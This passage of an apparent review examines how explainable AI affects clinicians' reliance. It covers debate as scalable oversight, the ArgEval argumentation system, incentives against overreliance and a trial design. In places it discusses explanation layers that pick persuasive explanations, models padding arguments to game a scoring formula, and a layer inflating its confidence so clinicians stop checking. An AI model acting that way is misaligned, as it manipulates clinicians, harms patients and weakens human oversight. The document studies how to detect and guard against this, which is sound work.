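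The drawback of evaluative AI is that it demands more thought, and people may prefer a simple recommendation, according to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study. Miller concedes this and says the approach suits infrequent, important decisions that leave time to explore. He also admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too.

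### Letting two systems argue

Debate also shows people both sides, but the opposing case comes from a second AI that is rewarded for winning. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs take opposite positions and reply to each other in turn, and a human judge picks the winner. Since only one can win, each is rewarded for exposing the other's false or misleading claims. The proposal depends on the hope that, in most debates, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

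The main experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits and a simple program as the judge. Two players, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, took turns revealing pixels, and the judge saw only six pixels of each image. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. Every pixel was real, so the experiment is unusually similar to letting an AI argue only through explanations. A single player who chose all six pixels to support a wrong digit could have misled the judge with entirely accurate information.

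Results with people are encouraging. In a study by Khan and colleagues, which Fan and colleagues cite, human judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 88% of the time after two language models debated the answer, compared with 60% without help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after hearing two opposed AI advisers than after hearing one, by 4% to 10% depending on the topic.

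A hospital could combine debate with an explanation-only channel. One layer would choose explanations that support the model's recommendation, and another would choose those that undermine it. If only one of five explanations is convincing, the opposing layer can show the clinician the other four, so she would no longer have to work out what the first layer left out.

But both layers would learn to persuade, and the clinician could still choose the more appealing case over the better one. Debaters in the story experiments could settle many disputes by quoting the text, while two layers arguing about a patient may have no evidence that decisive. If both rely on the same flawed model or the same mislabelled blood sample, neither can expose the error.

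### Making arguments checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail because they help only to the extent that they let people verify whether the AI's answer is correct, so an accurate account of the AI's reasoning isn't enough. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation.

This theory fits much of the evidence on explanations. A participant in Ardent's user study could compare a blurry image of a frog with a clear one by eye, and readers of Fan and colleagues' explanations were better at spotting wrong answers in mathematics than in medicine. Jabbour's heat maps correctly showed that a model had relied on the wrong part of an X-ray, but they gave clinicians no way to confirm the diagnosis. The theory may be a little too strict, since knowing that a model relied on something irrelevant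 is a good reason to ignore the model even if the right answer remains unclear.

Another approach is to build the recommendation out of arguments that people can check one at a time. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, present a system called ArgEval and apply it to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and lists arguments for and against each treatment. It gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and a condition for when it applies. For a particular patient, the software drops the arguments whose conditions aren't met and combines the rest with a fixed formula. Arguments on the same side combine like this:

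combined strength = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…

where *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are their strengths. Each treatment starts at 0.5. If the arguments against it, with combined strength *A*, outweigh the arguments for it, with combined strength *F*, then:

score = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *F*)

If the arguments for it are stronger, the score rises above 0.5 in the same way.

One test case was an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. Two arguments against surgery apply to him. Surgeons can't safely remove a tumour there (0.88), and trials in elderly patients haven't shown that removing the tumour prolongs life more than a biopsy does (0.7). The arguments for surgery apply only if removal is safe, so none of them apply to him. This gives *A* = 1 − (0.12 × 0.3) = 0.964 and a score of 0.02.

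ArgEval originally scored surgery at 0.51, level with treatments that might have helped him. The researchers looked through the arguments and found that the language model hadn't recognised a thalamic tumour as one that surgeons can't safely remove. They clarified the definition, and the score fell to 0.02. They also slightly changed the strengths of the arguments about a high dose of radiotherapy. ArgEval applies the same arguments to everyone, so these corrections carried over to other patients. Across 360 invented patients and nine treatments, the share of scores that matched the reference labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

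This protects against selective explanation in a way that Ardent can't. The score is calculated from the arguments shown on the screen, so a layer that left out an awkward argument would also change the recommendation. A clinician who rejects an argument can also remove it and see whether the recommendation changes. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) explain why feature scores often give people too little information to contest a decision. A score might show a loan applicant that her career breaks counted against her, but to object that the system penalises parental leave, she needs to see the rule that treats any break as a gap in employment.

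But ArgEval's explanations are faithful only to its arithmetic. A language model wrote the arguments and chose their strengths, and the formula doesn't test whether a strength of 0.88 is reasonable. Depending on the settings, ArgEval matched between 44% and 88% of labels. The measure was also generous, because the ranges for "recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended" overlap, and a score of exactly 0.5 seems to match all three. After the corrections, ArgEval did about as well as asking the same language model directly (87.8% against 87.75%), though it used much less computing. Dejl and colleagues ran no user study, and the people who found the errors were experts who already knew the right answer. A clinician's mistaken correction would spread to other patients just as easily as a good one.

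The formula also rewards repetition. One argument with a strength of 0.8 lifts a treatment from 0.5 to 0.9, and restating that argument in different words lifts it to 0.98. If developers trained the language model on whether clinicians agreed with it, it could learn to pad its case with restated arguments. Someone would have to check for duplicate arguments as well as false claims.

In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose using the same kind of calculation to rank options without recommending one. In their simplified example of a patient with a fever and a cough, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. They set out principles that any ranking should satisfy, such as that adding support for an option should never lower its rank, options with identical evidence should rank equally, and users should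 be able to challenge the result. They also want rankings to stay the same when the evidence changes slightly, but say it is unclear whether existing methods achieve this. This matters in practice because ArgEval's first ranking for the man with the thalamic tumour put surgery above a suitable drug by only 0.01.

Yin and colleagues present a research agenda but no data from users. A busy clinician could also treat the top item in a ranked list as a recommendation, which may bring back the problem that evaluative AI was meant to solve.

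### Changing how people use advice

Some safeguards change what the person does rather than changing the software. The simplest is to ask for a decision before showing any advice. Researchers have also made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer or click a button to get it. According to Miller, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that these methods, known as cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance slightly, particularly on wrong advice. Overall performance didn't improve significantly, and participants liked the most effective methods least.

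Experts who make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice may then discount that advice too much. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who had already made a judgement were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. Ardent already asks for a first judgement, so requiring one would add nothing there, but recording that judgement makes it possible to count harmful switches later.

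People may also follow advice because checking it isn't worth the trouble. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can be rational. Someone who wants to maximise their own payoff will accept the AI's answer whenever

*p*(AI) ≥ *p*(person) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

where *p* is the chance of being right, *λ* is the cost of the effort, *γ* is the reward for a right answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort costs a tenth of what is at stake, a person who would be right 79% of the time will still defer to an AI that is right 70% of the time. A better explanation won't change this unless it makes checking easier.

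In a test of one remedy, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. The control group earned 6p for each right answer. A second group earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus if they had solved the image themselves. A third also earned 3p, with a 6p bonus for solving images on which the AI had low confidence.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
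| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Paying for all independent work backfired because many participants clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus, as several of them said. Some of the apparent fall in reliance is therefore not real, even in the group with targeted bonuses.

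The targeted bonus did better, and it helped most where people had something to add. But the overall gain of one percentage point is weak evidence. Holstein and colleagues report it as statistically significant, although 60 people per group would not normally be enough to detect a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. People with the targeted bonus also got through fewer images, reported a higher mental load, and relied less on the AI even where it was better than they were.

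A hospital would probably give clinicians extra time for doubtful cases instead of paying them by the diagnosis. Either way, the scheme depends on the model's confidence being reported accurately, because a layer that could inflate that confidence could also remove clinicians' incentive to check the model.

Disclosure would mean telling the clinician what the layer is trying to achieve. Rahman and colleagues recommend making an AI's goals visible. Noticing the tailoring didn't protect the people in their experiment, but nobody told them about the AI's assigned ranking until the end. An early warning about its goal might have worked better.

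A notice would have to be specific to be useful. If it said "This system chooses explanations that have led clinicians to agree", a reader would have reason to doubt the explanation but wouldn't know how much to doubt it. It would help her more to know that the layer chose one of five explanations, and to be able to open the other four with one click.

### How to test an explanation-only system

None of these safeguards removes the need to test whether a particular system misleads people. The evidence so far suggests one way to design that test.

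1. **Use cases with known answers.** They should be new to both the model and the layer, and they should be simulated or historical, because nobody should give deliberately wrong advice about a patient awaiting treatment.
2. **Randomise wrong advice.** For the same case, some clinicians get right advice and others get wrong advice. The wrong advice should come from a real model with a real flaw, as in Jabbour's study, because an explainer can't faithfully explain a recommendation that the experimenters made up.
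3. **Compare at least three groups.** One sees the recommendation alone, one sees it with a fixed set of explanations, and one sees it with explanations that the trained layer selects. The last two should see the same number of explanations, so that any difference comes from the selection and not from the amount of reading.
4. **Record the decision and the clinician's confidence before and after the advice.** This shows who switched and whether they became surer than the evidence warranted.
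5. **Report helpful and harmful switches separately**, each as a share of the cases where that kind of switch was possible.

Wrong advice has to be common enough in a test to measure how people respond to it. If 40 clinicians judge 25 cases each and the model is wrong 5% of the time, the test yields only 50 decisions with wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had this problem. Its analysis of when doctors resisted advice rested on 48 decisions, and its estimates of harmful reliance were imprecise because wrong recommendations were uncommon. The paper also suggests pairing right and wrong advice with evidence that supports it, evidence that is merely on the same topic, evidence that contradicts it, or no evidence. If the first two persuade people equally, those people are responding to the presence of evidence and not to its content.

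But if half the advice is wrong, participants may notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work. One solution is to run part of the test at the error rate expected in practice.

A made-up example shows why the two kinds of switch need separate rates. Each group makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the advice is right in 800 of them. Before seeing the advice, clinicians are right 70% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong. Right advice could therefore correct 240 wrong decisions, and wrong advice could spoil 140 right ones.

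| | Recommendation alone | Fixed explanations | Explanations selected for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful switches, out of 240 | 120 (50%) | 144 (60%) | 180 (75%) |
| Harmful switches, out of 140 | 28 (20%) | 28 (20%) | 63 (45%) |
| Final accuracy | 79.2% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| Final agreement with the model | 76.8% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

The selected explanations give the highest accuracy, but they also more than double the number of harmful switches, which would not show up in a study that reported only accuracy. Compared with the fixed explanations, they correct 36 more mistakes and cause 35 more, so they are worth using only if a harmful switch is hardly any worse than a missed correction.

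The apparent benefit also depends on the model staying accurate. Suppose its advice is right only 60% of the time at another hospital, but the explanations and the rates at which clinicians respond stay the same. Accuracy would be 73.4% with the recommendation alone, 75.2% with fixed explanations and 70.9% with the selected ones, so the ranking would change.

A harmful switch doesn't by itself prove manipulation. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by how the decision turned out and judging it by whether relying on the AI was a sensible strategy. But if people switch wrongly more often with selected explanations than with fixed ones, on the same cases and with the same advice, the way the layer selects explanations is responsible.

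Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, warn against designing clinical systems around measures of trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task, because these can miss how clinicians benefit from a tool. A doctor who rejects the advice but orders a blood test because of it has used it well, but a count of switches would not record this. The test should therefore let clinicians ask for more information, as they would at work, and record when they do. A hospital that let the layer keep learning would also need to repeat the test, because its explanations may be quite different six months later.
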